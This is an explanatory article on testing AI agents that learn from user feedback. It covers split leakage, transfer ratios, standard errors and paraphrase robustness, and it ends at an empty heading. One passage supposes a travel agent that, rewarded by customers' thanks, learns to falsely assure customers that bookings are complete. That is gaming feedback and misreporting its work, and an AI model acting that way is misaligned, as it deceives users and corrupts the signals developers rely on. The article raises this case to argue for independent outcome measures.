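# Held-out evaluation of AI agents that learn from user feedback

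## How agents learn from users, and what a held-out test has to show

Held-out evaluation means testing a learning system on tasks it did not learn from. Machine learning has relied on it for decades, but it is harder to do well with AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search, code or a booking system. Some agents keep changing after release because they store what users tell them, receive rewritten instructions, or are trained further on records of how people reacted. Each such change is an *update*. Developers hope an update will make the agent better at new requests, and a held-out test measures whether it does.

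### One turn of the loop

Take a travel-booking agent that learns from its customers' corrections. The agent is imaginary, and all its numbers are inventions for illustration. One turn of its learning runs like this:

1. Request: a customer asks for a flight to Lisbon on Thursday, returning on Sunday.
2. Attempt: the agent searches, books a 6:10 departure and reports back.
3. Reaction: the customer writes, "I can't do flights that early." She might also have thanked the agent, asked again in other words, rebooked the flight herself or closed the window. Anything a user says or does counts as *user feedback* once someone takes it as a sign of how well the agent did.
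4. Reading: a program, usually another language model, decides what the reaction means.
5. Update: the system changes the agent accordingly.
6. Next request: the changed agent serves the next customer, and the loop starts again.

An agent could draw at least three lessons from the customer's sentence: that she dislikes early flights, that customers in general dislike them, or that the 6:10 to Lisbon is a bad flight. If she asks for the same trip next month, an agent that learned any of these lessons will please her. The lessons lead to different choices only on other requests, such as when the same customer is flying to Oslo, or a different customer wants to be in Lisbon by breakfast.

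### Where an update can go

The simplest place for an agent to store what it learns is a memory, a collection of text that it searches before acting. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built such a system, PAHF, in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. Its language model never changes. When a user makes a request, the agent retrieves the notes about that user that are closest in meaning to the request. If the request is still ambiguous, the agent asks a question and stores the answer before acting. The user can correct the result afterwards.

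The system processes a user's answers to the agent's questions and corrections of its mistakes in the same way. A language model first decides whether the user's remark contains personal information worth keeping. If it doesn't, as with "Thank you", the memory stays unchanged. If it does, the model condenses the remark into a short note, and the system looks up the most similar existing note. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold, the model merges the two notes into one that replaces the old note; otherwise the system adds the new note. Each user's notes are kept separate.

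Liang and colleagues give the example of a user called Kate. On the first day she asks for her favourite drink, and the agent asks what it is and brings Coke. On the second day she is sleepy and asks for a drink, gets Coke again, and explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day the agent brings tea, but Kate now prefers coffee when sleepy. A correct note can therefore fail because the agent applies it too broadly, and it can also go out of date, which is why PAHF's four-phase test changes the users' preferences halfway through.

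An update can also go into the agent's written instructions or the code around the model. Programs that do this automatically are called prompt optimisers, and *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent one. It divides its training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, it takes one version of the instructions from a pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts, scores and any comments, and rewrites one component's instructions. If the new version scores better on the same batch, GEPA runs it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA picks the version with the highest average score on the selection set. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout.

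GEPA's comments normally come from an automatic scorer, such as a compiler's error messages. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can also use explanations written by human graders, and customers' corrections could be supplied in the same way. Most such editing is still manual. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design.

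*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the deepest kind of change, training the model's weights while people use it. The project is named after OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, but has no direct connection to OpenClaw's core team, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. The model runs on a server that already receives the user's next message, so the system can use that message as a reaction to the previous answer. A separate judge model reads both and scores the answer +1, −1 or 0.

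A score alone doesn't show what the agent should have done differently. When the reaction contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes hints of one to three sentences. The server picks the hint that least changes the model's own likely wordings, appends it to the original request, and computes how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) would have been at each point of the old answer if the model had seen the hint. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, with a cap on the difference at any one token to prevent a strange hint from badly damaging the model. A single training objective adds the signals from the score and the hints, and personal agents are trained one step after every 16 collected samples.

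Wang and colleagues tried this with three simulated users, each played by a language model. A student wants homework help without the bold text and numbered lists that look AI-written, a teaching assistant wants grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wants warm phrases. Each session opens with a fixed message that does not mention the preference, and the preference counts as learned once the first reply satisfies the user in three consecutive sessions. When all three users trained one shared model, learning took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two memory systems. When a separate model was trained for each user, the advantage almost disappeared (15.0 sessions, compared with 15.1 for both memory systems).

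The test usefully leaves the preference out of the opening message, so the agent must have retained it to satisfy it. But the criteria cover only formatting, length and warmth, so an agent could pass with a wrong solution to the homework.

### What a reaction leaves out

Explicit feedback is a verdict the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-down. It doesn't include the user's reason, and some users never give any. Implicit feedback is whatever a system can infer from ordinary conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied implicit feedback in two large collections of real chats, using five types from earlier work: praising the response, rewording the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something missing. Even a correction counts as implicit under this scheme, because the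 user is only trying to get the task done.

In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. Some of the praise was for going along with harmful requests, and nobody should want to train a model on that. Detecting feedback automatically was also difficult. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini complete conversations and their improved prompt, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

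Reading feedback more accurately does not settle how to count an ambiguous reaction. Suppose the traveller says nothing about her Lisbon flight and goes on to ask about hotels. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a prompt that lists moving on as a sign of positive feedback. OpenClaw-RL's judge has a similar rule and also scores thanks as success. PAHF would store nothing. If a user thanks the agent for a failed task, whether that does any damage therefore depends partly on how the agent learns. PAHF's filter would keep the thanks out of memory, while OpenClaw-RL can update the model's weights in a way that makes the same failure more likely.

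Behaviour that looks like satisfaction may also have another cause. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), chatbot responses chosen because they were likely to draw a reply were the most controversial of any variant tested, possibly because people write back when provoked. A signal that combined conversation length with signs of joy reduced controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

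### Practice tasks, selection set, held-out set

Testing an agent that learns from user feedback requires three separate groups of tasks. The agent learns from feedback on the *practice tasks*. Scores on the *selection set* decide which proposed update to keep. The *held-out set* contains tasks used for neither purpose. Nie and colleagues divided their tasks this way when they had a language model rewrite the code of an agent for command-line work. They used 35 tasks for training, 15 for choosing among versions and 50 for the test, plus a second benchmark to see whether the improvement carried over.

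Held-out tasks have to be kept separate from every part of the learning loop. *JET* (2026), which adapts shopping agents, hides them from the model that proposes changes, the judge that evaluates those changes and the rule that picks the winner. If a held-out task leaks to any of these, it becomes a practice or selection task, even if the agent never trained on it directly.

The central quantity is the *held-out gain*:

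held-out gain = score on the held-out set after learning − score on the held-out set before learning

The score before learning matters because the three groups may differ in difficulty. After a month of corrections, the travel agent's results might look like this, where a success means that the booking database holds the trip the customer asked for:

| Tasks (invented numbers) | Number | Before learning | After learning |
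|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 200 | 52% | 81% |
| Selection set | 50 | 52% | 74% |
| Held-out set | 100 | 50% | 58% |

The gain is 29 points on the practice tasks and 22 on the selection set, but only 8 on the held-out tasks, so a developer who watches only one of the first two would overestimate how much the agent improves on new tasks.

### Three failures that look like progress

One explanation for such a gap is that the agent memorised its practice tasks. Its memory might hold the note "for Lisbon, book the 9:40", which came from a real correction and works whenever that request comes back. Instructions can also keep details from practice tasks. One prompt that GEPA produced for a question-answering system grew from a single line to a page of mostly general advice, but it includes a sample search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, apparently left over from a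 practice question. One such example does no harm, but a page full of them would mainly help the system answer the practice questions.

New tasks expose memorisation as long as they are new in the right way. If the agent has learned to rely on particular phrases, the test needs familiar requests in different words. If a lesson is supposed to help all customers, the test needs customers whose corrections the agent never received. Testing PAHF on new customers would be unfair, because Kate's notes are meant to help only Kate. A fair test would keep Kate and change the situation.

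The loop may also have kept changes that scored well by luck. Suppose a prompt optimiser writes twenty new versions of the travel agent's instructions and none is better than the old one. A few will still beat it on 50 selection tasks by chance, and the loop will keep the highest scorer and log an improvement. This can happen even if the agent has memorised nothing and never practised on the selection tasks. Only tasks that weren't used to choose the version can reveal the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports experiments in which the winning version's score on a 16-item selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points.

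The feedback may also have rewarded the wrong thing. Suppose the travel agent often forgets to add a checked bag but assures the customer that everything is arranged. The customer thanks it and discovers the mistake only at the airport. If thanks count as success, the agent learns to give assurances. These work on every customer, whatever the destination, so the habit carries over fully to new tasks. If the share of customers who thank the agent on the 100 held-out requests rises from 62% to 88%, while correct bookings go from 50% to 58% as before, a held-out test scored by thanks would show a gain of 26 points, even though at least 30 of the 88 thanked requests failed.

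More new tasks, or more varied ones, would only confirm the 26 points. Exposing the error requires an *independent outcome*, a measure of success that does not depend on the user's reaction, such as the final state of the booking database. Such a measure would reveal it on the practice tasks too. Kongsilp (2026) used one in *Learning through Discernment*, on a customer-service benchmark where the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database. There, 80% of the lessons an agent had drawn from customers' reactions came from failures for which the customer had thanked it. The program had interpreted those reactions correctly, but the customers did not know the agent had failed.

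## Designing held-out tasks

In the invented results above, the travel agent gained 8 points on 100 tasks it had not learned from. The importance of that gain depends on what the tasks were. If they were familiar trips on other dates, the agent has learned to handle other dates, but it has learned something much broader if they included refunds and cancellations, which no customer had ever corrected it on.

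### From near to far

Many test tasks come from a *template*, a request with blanks in it, such as "Book a flight to [city] on [day], returning on [day]". Filling in the blanks produces one instance. A held-out task can differ from practice in its blanks, or in much more than that:

| What is new | Example for the travel agent | What a gain would support |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Porto on Friday instead of Lisbon on Thursday | It handles familiar requests with other details |
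| Template | "Find me the cheapest weekend in Lisbon in May" | It handles other requests of a familiar kind |
| Task type | Cancelling a trip and claiming the refund | What it learned about booking helps with other work |
| Tools or domain | Reserving restaurants through an unfamiliar system | It has learned habits that don't depend on the travel tools |
| User | A customer who never gave feedback | Its lessons suit customers in general |
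| Date | Requests from the following month | The improvement lasts while prices and websites change |

The developer can combine a new user or a later date with any of the other rows, since a new customer may well ask for a familiar trip. To test for new users, the developer has to keep all of a customer's requests on the same side of the split. To test for later dates, the developer collects feedback up to a cut-off and draws the held-out tasks from after it. The old version of the agent must then attempt the later tasks too, because otherwise the effect of a redesigned airline website could be mistaken for a loss of skill. Requests that differ from the practice requests only in wording need a separate test, because the correct outcome stays the same.

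In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues proposed that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out set should differ from its training set. They distinguished four levels of generality. A benchmark for one fixed kind of problem, such as American grade-school maths, needs only fresh problems of that kind. If the agent must do one task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site whose layout may change, the held-out samples should include such changes. A benchmark for agents that work across a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs held-out tasks, and one for fully general agents needs held-out domains. Only five of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined, including one of the eight domain-wide benchmarks, had a suitable held-out set or a stated plan for one.

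Their main example was STeP, which then led the leaderboard of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than double the best of WebArena's original baseline agents. Its developers had written rules for the benchmark's particular tasks. To find a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for instance, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the site's address. That was reasonable because the developers wanted to solve a known set of tasks, but the rule stops working if the site changes its addresses. An agent that learns from corrections could store equally narrow rules, like the earlier note to book the 9:40 for Lisbon.

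### How a split leaks

The test closest to practice repeats a practice task exactly, and a simple script can pass it. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded successful runs of a frontier model on two benchmarks for agents that operate a computer or a phone. A script of about one megabyte then repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. The script succeeded on 71.1% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model, and on 41.5% of MobileWorld tasks, compared with 32.7% for the model.

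The script can beat the model because it needs only one success to copy. If the model solves a task with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is also the script's expected score on the task, provided the environment always starts and responds in the same way. For a task that the model solves half the time, five recorded attempts give the script an expected score of 97%. An agent that stores successful runs in memory can likewise copy them when it repeats its practice tasks.

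This kind of replay usually fails when the values change. D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated phone apps whose data, visual theme and starting screen vary independently. The model scored 45.7% there, and the script scored 6.9%. Varying the values creates some bad tasks, so DigiWorld's software checks that each task is possible, fits the data already in the app and isn't already complete at the start. A travel test with random dates would need the same checks, since some dates have no flights.

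An agent could still have memorised a fixed procedure and only be filling in the details, and a careless split will not reveal this. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated versions of nine everyday apps, such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, and a program checks the final state of the database. Its 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios with three variants each. Suppose a developer shuffles the tasks and uses 600 for practice and 150 for testing. For each test task, the chance that both other variants are also in the test set is (149/749) × (148/748), or about 4%. The other 96% of test tasks would have at least one near-copy among the practice tasks.

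A systematic rule for splitting tasks can also put related tasks in both training and test. *EMMA* (2026), a study of memory for groups of agents, split KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 tasks in six domains that comes without a split. It sorted the tasks by identifier within each domain and difficulty level and put every fifth one into training. This works if neighbouring tasks are unrelated. In AppWorld, however, the identifier consists of a scenario code followed by a variant number, so variants of the same scenario sit next to each other. Taking every fifth task from one sorted list would give 150 training tasks from 150 different scenarios. The other 300 variants of those scenarios would make up half of the 600 test tasks.

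AppWorld's official split avoids this by assigning each scenario to a single set, and *EMMA* uses it unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) lists 35 scenarios for training, 20 for development, 56 for the normal test and 139 for the challenge test, which also involves apps that never occur in training. Chen and colleagues found only 90 of the 105 training tasks available.

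Real user requests don't come with scenario codes, so a developer has to find the groups first:

1. Label each request with its customer, its conversation and, as far as possible, its template.
2. Assign whole groups to practice, selection or the held-out set. For a claim about new templates, the groups are templates. For a claim about new users, they are customers.
3. Look for near-duplicates that the labels missed. Replacing names, dates and numbers with placeholders exposes requests that are otherwise identical. A model that measures similarity of meaning can then find the closest practice request for each held-out one.
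4. Compare the solutions as well, because two requests that look different may need the same sequence of tool calls.
5. Read the closest pairs, and move or delete any task that a practice recipe would solve.
6. Freeze the lists. *EMMA*'s software stores a digital fingerprint of its splits and refuses to run if the lists no longer match it.

A test of new values requires near-copies of the training tasks, so the developer does not group tasks by template. Presenting such a test as evidence about new kinds of request is a mistake.

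### The transfer ratio

To compare near and far tests, a developer can divide each held-out gain by the gain on practice tasks:

transfer ratio = gain on held-out tasks ÷ gain on practice tasks

Suppose the travel agent goes through another round of learning, and its developer now has two held-out sets:

| Tasks (invented numbers) | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 60% | 84% | 24 points | |
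| New instances of known templates | 60% | 78% | 18 points | 0.75 |
| New task types | 55% | 61% | 6 points | 0.25 |

Three quarters of the improvement carries over to new trips, but only a quarter carries over to requests such as refunds. If the developer had mixed both kinds of task in one held-out set, the average would not have shown this difference.

The ratio is unreliable when the practice gain is small. If the practice score rises by 2 points and the held-out score by 3, the ratio is 1.5, but a few lucky tasks could account for both gains. If the practice score falls slightly while the held-out score rises, the ratio is negative and isn't useful. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the agent learned, since gains of only 4 points on both sets give a ratio of 1.0. Reports should therefore include both gains with the ratio, which isn't worth calculating when the practice gain could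 be noise.

### New scenarios and new apps

The studies below give some idea of how well trained agents usually transfer what they learn to new tasks. They used automatic scores or expert demonstrations, which are more reliable than user feedback, so agents that learn from users may well transfer less. They also compare near and far test tasks without reporting scores for the training tasks. Dividing the far gain by the near gain gives a figure similar to the transfer ratio, but it doesn't reflect what the agent memorised from individual training tasks.

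Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 24 AppWorld scenarios, or 72 tasks. They used reinforcement learning, which makes the choices in a model's better attempts more likely. The model tried each task six times, and the reward for an attempt was the share of automatic checks it passed. Success rose from 39.2% to 71.3% on the 168 normal test tasks, all from new scenarios, and from 21.0% to 45.7% on the 417 challenge tasks. The near gain, on normal tasks, was 32.1 points and the far gain, on challenge tasks, was 24.7, a far-to-near ratio of 0.77.

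The challenge score gained fewer points than the normal score but improved more in relative terms, more than doubling while the normal score rose by about 80%. A report that gives only percentage improvements would suggest that training helped more with unfamiliar apps. *ExpHarness* (2026) describes the challenge tasks as also requiring complex sequences across several apps, so the smaller gain in points can't be attributed to unfamiliar apps alone.

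After training, the model looked up an app's documentation about 1.6 times as often, gave up after a failed call about a third as often, and used far fewer made-up passwords. These habits are useful in any app, which helps to explain why so much of what it learned carried over. By contrast, training on AppWorld's own solution code cut success on the normal test from 39.2% to 6.2%, even though the examples were correct. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model five times, which shows how much its scores vary between runs but not whether repeating the training would have worked equally well.

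### New task types in a familiar world

ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent acts through text commands. Its official split contains 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in "seen" surroundings and 134 in "unseen" ones. ScienceWorld is a similar simulation for school science experiments. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, argue that both official tests are too similar to the training tasks. ALFWorld's six task types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, appear in both the training and test sets, and so do ScienceWorld's ten topics. A 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning on expert examples scored 94.1% on ALFWorld's unseen set, compared with 89.6% for a rule-based expert.

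Ferraz and colleagues therefore divided the tasks by type. In ALFWorld, they trained on placing an object, cleaning one and placing it, and examining one under a lamp. They held out heating, cooling and handling two objects. That left 73 test tasks of the trained "easy" types and 61 of the new "hard" types. In ScienceWorld, the easy side included boiling, melting and finding animals, and the hard side included genetics, growing plants and electrical circuits. The results for one model, Ministral 3-8B, were:

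| Test tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, trained types | 8.2% | 98.6% | 90.4 points |
| ALFWorld, new types | 0.0% | 34.4% | 34.4 points |
| ScienceWorld, trained types | 14.4% | 38.8% | 24.4 points |
| ScienceWorld, new types | 5.1% | 15.6% | 10.5 points |

The ratio is about 0.4 in both worlds. Someone who tested only the task types the agent was trained on in ALFWorld would have concluded that it had almost nothing left to learn.

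In the same study, Ferraz and colleagues also tested an agent that learns through memory. They left the model untrained and pasted the most similar past runs into its instructions. With two runs from easy ALFWorld types, it scored 47.3% on easy tasks and 11.5% on hard ones. With four, it scored 63.0% and 7.1%. More memories clearly helped with familiar types and may have hurt on new ones, though the drop amounts to fewer than three of the 61 hard tasks. When the four runs came from hard types instead, the score on hard tasks rose to 62.8%. Such an agent may be very useful, but the test no longer involves new task types, because the worked examples in its memory count as practice.

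Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, also divided ALFWorld into easy and hard tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on the easy tasks, and its success on the hard ones rose from 21.4% to 89.7%. When Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on their easy tasks, it reached only 21.3% on their hard ones. The different training methods may explain part of the gap, but the two groups also define "hard" differently. Xi and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the untrained model solved them in eight attempts, so heating, cooling and cleaning tasks can appear in both the easy and hard sets. Their hard tasks are probably difficult examples of task types the model saw in training.

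Splitting tasks by score can also push the ratio above 1. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Xi and colleagues trained a model on easy tasks, which raised its score from 44.1% to 88.1% on easy test tasks and from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard ones. The ratio was 1.37, mainly because the easy tasks had less room for improvement. Chance may have contributed a little, but it could not produce a 60-point gain. Some tasks count as hard only because the model had eight unlucky attempts, and their scores would rise on a retest even without training.

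### New environments

Xi and colleagues' second test went further. They trained the model in one of five environments and tested it in the other four, which had different commands and needed different knowledge. SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves making items as in Minecraft, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains in points were:

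| Trained in | Gain there | Average gain in the other four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 | 0.08 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 | 0.40 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 | 0.14 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 | −0.15 |

SearchQA has by far the highest ratio because the model improved so little on SearchQA itself, but training on TextCraft helped more on other tasks.

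The effect varied widely around these averages. Training on search raised the score in WebShop, the shopping environment, by 18.5 points, while training in BabyAI cut it from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to rely on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. A test inside BabyAI would have shown the 22-point improvement there but not the drop in WebShop.

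Their third test trained the model in several environments one after another. The model kept nearly all of its earlier skill. For example, it scored 86.5% on WebShop after training there, and still scored 86.3% after further training in TextCraft. But it got worse in environments it had never trained in. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, but only 23.0% after further training in BabyAI. Testing an agent on its old tasks therefore can't replace testing it on unfamiliar ones.

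Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can do much more harm. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld raised its score there by 36.5 points but lowered its ScienceWorld score by 33.2 points. They also retrained AgentGym, an agent trained on many environments, without any ALFWorld examples. Its ALFWorld success rate fell from 61.9% to 5.9%, so nearly all of its success on these household tasks had depended on training on ALFWorld.

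When the commands, the knowledge and the goals all change at once, an evaluator can't tell which change caused a poor score. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) changes the tools but keeps the goal fixed. It uses 100 templates for phone tasks in ten categories, such as calendars, maps and music, written without reference to any particular app. It adds 41 new apps, all chosen before any agent was tested, to the 11 from an existing benchmark. It pairs a task with an app only if the app supports the goal, a program can check the result, and a person can finish the task using the same controls as the agent. The travel agent's developer could similarly test it by requesting the same trips through a second booking system.

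### How many tasks, and which comparison

Small test sets make all these gains uncertain. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true success rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. At 50% success, the standard error is about 8 points with 40 tasks and 2.5 points with 400, so ten times as many tasks make the result only about three times as precise. The standard error formula also fails when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. An agent that solves five tasks out of five would get a standard error of zero. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for such cases, which for this agent runs from 57% to 100%.

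A gain is less certain than a single score because it is the difference between two scores. If the old and new versions each attempt a different set of 400 tasks and score near 50%, the standard error of the gain is about 3.5 points. The travel agent's 6-point gain on new task types would then be less than two standard errors and could easily be luck.

The developer can do better by giving both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are easy and others are nearly impossible, and with separate sets one version may simply draw the easier ones. With the same tasks, this difference cancels out, and only the tasks whose outcome changed matter. If g is the share of tasks that went from failure to success and l the share that went from success to failure, then

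standard error of the gain = √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

Suppose that 40 of the 400 tasks improved and 16 got worse. The gain is still 6 points, but its standard error falls to 1.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck. Both versions must start from the same state, with the same flights on offer.

McNemar's test uses the same idea. If an update made no difference, a changed outcome would be as likely to be an improvement as a loss, so 40 against 16 would be like getting 40 heads in 56 coin tosses. Ferraz and colleagues used this test to compare their agents. In one comparison, adding retrieved examples to a fine-tuned model raised its score on hard ScienceWorld tasks from 15.6% to 28.1%, or from 10 to 18 successes on 64 tasks. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level.

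These formulas assume that tasks are independent, but variants of one template are not. AppWorld also measures how many scenarios an agent completes, meaning that it solves all three variants. Chen and colleagues' trained model solved 71.3% of the normal test tasks. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed about 36% of the scenarios (0.713³), but it completed 53.6%. In the extreme case where all three variants always succeed or fail together, the 168 tasks would be only as informative as 56 independent tasks, and at 50% success the standard error would be 6.7 points instead of 3.9.

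One remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole scenarios, with all their variants, instead of single tasks. D'Oro and colleagues do this within each app and then average across the apps. They treat the apps as a fixed collection, so their intervals apply only to those apps. For a claim about unfamiliar apps, each app counts as roughly one observation, however many tasks it contains. Xi and colleagues had five environments, which gave 20 pairs of training and unseen test environments for each model. With the larger model, scores rose in 15 pairs and fell in five, with changes ranging from −18.3 to +18.5 points. The average gain of 3.4 points is weak evidence about performance in a new environment, because only five were tested.

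## Testing whether learning survives rephrasing

A held-out test can change only the wording of a task. Suppose the travel agent's practice requests came through a form, so nearly all of them read like "Book a flight to Lisbon on Thursday, returning on Sunday". Another customer writes, "I need to be in Lisbon from Thursday to Sunday." Her request is a *paraphrase*, a different wording of a request for which the same outcome is correct. Here, that means the booking database should end up in the same state. If the agent has learned how to book trips, it should serve her about as well as the customers who used the form.

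Early work on wording tested single questions rather than tasks with many steps. Sclar and colleagues (2024) showed that a prompt's formatting could change a language model's accuracy by many points. Mizrahi and colleagues found similar effects with paraphrased instructions and called for testing models on several prompts instead of one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each. The resulting 264,761 paraphrases were given to 34 models, with the answer options in their original order.

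The models' scores fell significantly, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. The 34 models' average scores on the original questions ranged from 24%, about what guessing would achieve, to 87%, so a model could lose several points without changing places. Two versions of a learning agent may be only a few points apart, so this stability is weak evidence that their order would also hold.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

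Different kinds of rewording can break an agent in different places, and each carries its own risk of changing the task:

| What changes | Example for the travel agent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The verb | "Reserve a flight to Lisbon…" | "Reserve" may mean holding a seat without paying |
| The name of a thing | "Book a flight to the Portuguese capital…" | The new name may also fit something else |
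| Sentence structure | "Thursday is when I fly to Lisbon, and Sunday is when I return. Please book it." | The dates may end up attached to the wrong flight |
| Spelling | "book a fligth to lisbon thurs, back sun" | A typo may produce another date or city |
| Directness | "Is my Thursday flight to Lisbon booked yet?" | The customer may only want an answer |

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) built such a set for ALFWorld, the simulated household, in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They took 226 instructions, such as putting a book on a side table, and reworded the action in nine ways and the objects in two. The action rewordings ranged from a new verb to a hint that the side table is missing a book. For the objects, they added a detail ("hardcover book") or used another name ("novel"). They also combined each action rewording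 with each object rewording, which added 18 types for a total of 29 types and 6,554 paraphrases. Because they varied the action and the objects separately, they could tell which one caused a failure.

A developer can build a set for another agent as follows:

1. Choose requests whose correct outcome a program can check.
2. Have a model other than the agent write several candidates of each type. It must not add or drop details, or settle anything the original leaves open. An agent that writes its own test may favour phrases it handles well. Lunardi and colleagues' set has this weakness for one model, since GPT-4o mini was also among the 34 they tested.
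3. Give each pair of requests to a separate judge model and ask whether both require exactly the same outcome.
4. Choose a varied selection from the accepted candidates, because two that differ by a comma test the same thing.
5. Have people check a sample before anyone sees the agent's results.
6. Keep some wordings, and preferably one whole style, out of practice.

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies, which are models that turn a camera image and an instruction into arm movements. For each of 40 tasks in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark, a model wrote ten paraphrases of the instruction in each of five styles. Each paraphrase had to pass a judge model and a text-similarity check. The acceptance rates were 97.9% for typos and casing, 94.2% for a more conversational style, 94.0% for word substitutions, 93.2% for general rephrasings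 and 91.0% for new sentence structures.

Of the 118 rejections, 115 came from the judge and three from the similarity check. That check converts each sentence into a list of numbers and computes the cosine between the two lists, which is close to 1 when the sentences resemble each other. One candidate used the word "drop" for an object that the robot was supposed to place carefully. Its cosine was 0.93, above the cut-off of 0.55, but the judge rejected it because dropping something is a different task. A similarity check would probably also accept "Tuesday" in place of "Thursday", which would ruin a travel test.

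The judge was not strict enough either. One of the researchers read the 240 paraphrases used in the experiments, without knowing their type, and decided that 78 of them, or 32%, changed the task. Kim and colleagues had three people read 328 of their pairs and, after resolving the disagreements, counted 97.3% as equivalent. Part of this gap may be because some readers were stricter than others. Li and colleagues also picked the accepted candidates that differed most from each other, which may have favoured doubtful ones. Because the rates differ so much, a developer has to measure the error rate on the new set instead of relying on another project's.

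### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Suppose the developer runs every wording of every task several times. Let s be the share of successful runs for one task in one wording. Three measures summarise the results:

mean over wordings = average of s over all tasks and wordings

worst wording = average over tasks of the lowest s among that task's wordings

spread = highest average score of any wording type − lowest average score of any wording type

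Two trips are enough to show how they differ:

| Success rate (invented numbers) | Form wording | Hint | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon trip | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Oslo trip | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The mean is 73% and the spread is 20 points. The worst-wording score is only 50%, the average of 40% and 60%, because the two trips fail with different wordings. Li and colleagues saw the same unevenness in OpenVLA, a robot policy that had learned each task from a single fixed sentence. On ten tasks that involved moving a bowl, its success rate fell from 85.6% with the original sentences to 47.6% with general rephrasings. The rate rose from 84% to 92% on one of these tasks and fell from 72% to 16% on another.

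Another measure counts changed results:

flip share = number of tasks whose result differs between two runs ÷ number of tasks

A test can also require the agent to succeed every time. Benchmarks for agents that use tools often report *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k for one task = p^k

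An agent that succeeds 80% of the time completes four attempts in a row only 41% of the time. In practice p is unknown, and the developer has c successes in R runs. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(R, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, the estimate is 70/210, or 33%. Raising the measured 80% to the fourth power would give 41%, but this shortcut overestimates on average.

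The developer has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but their pass^4 scores are 50% and about 6%.

### Separating wording from chance

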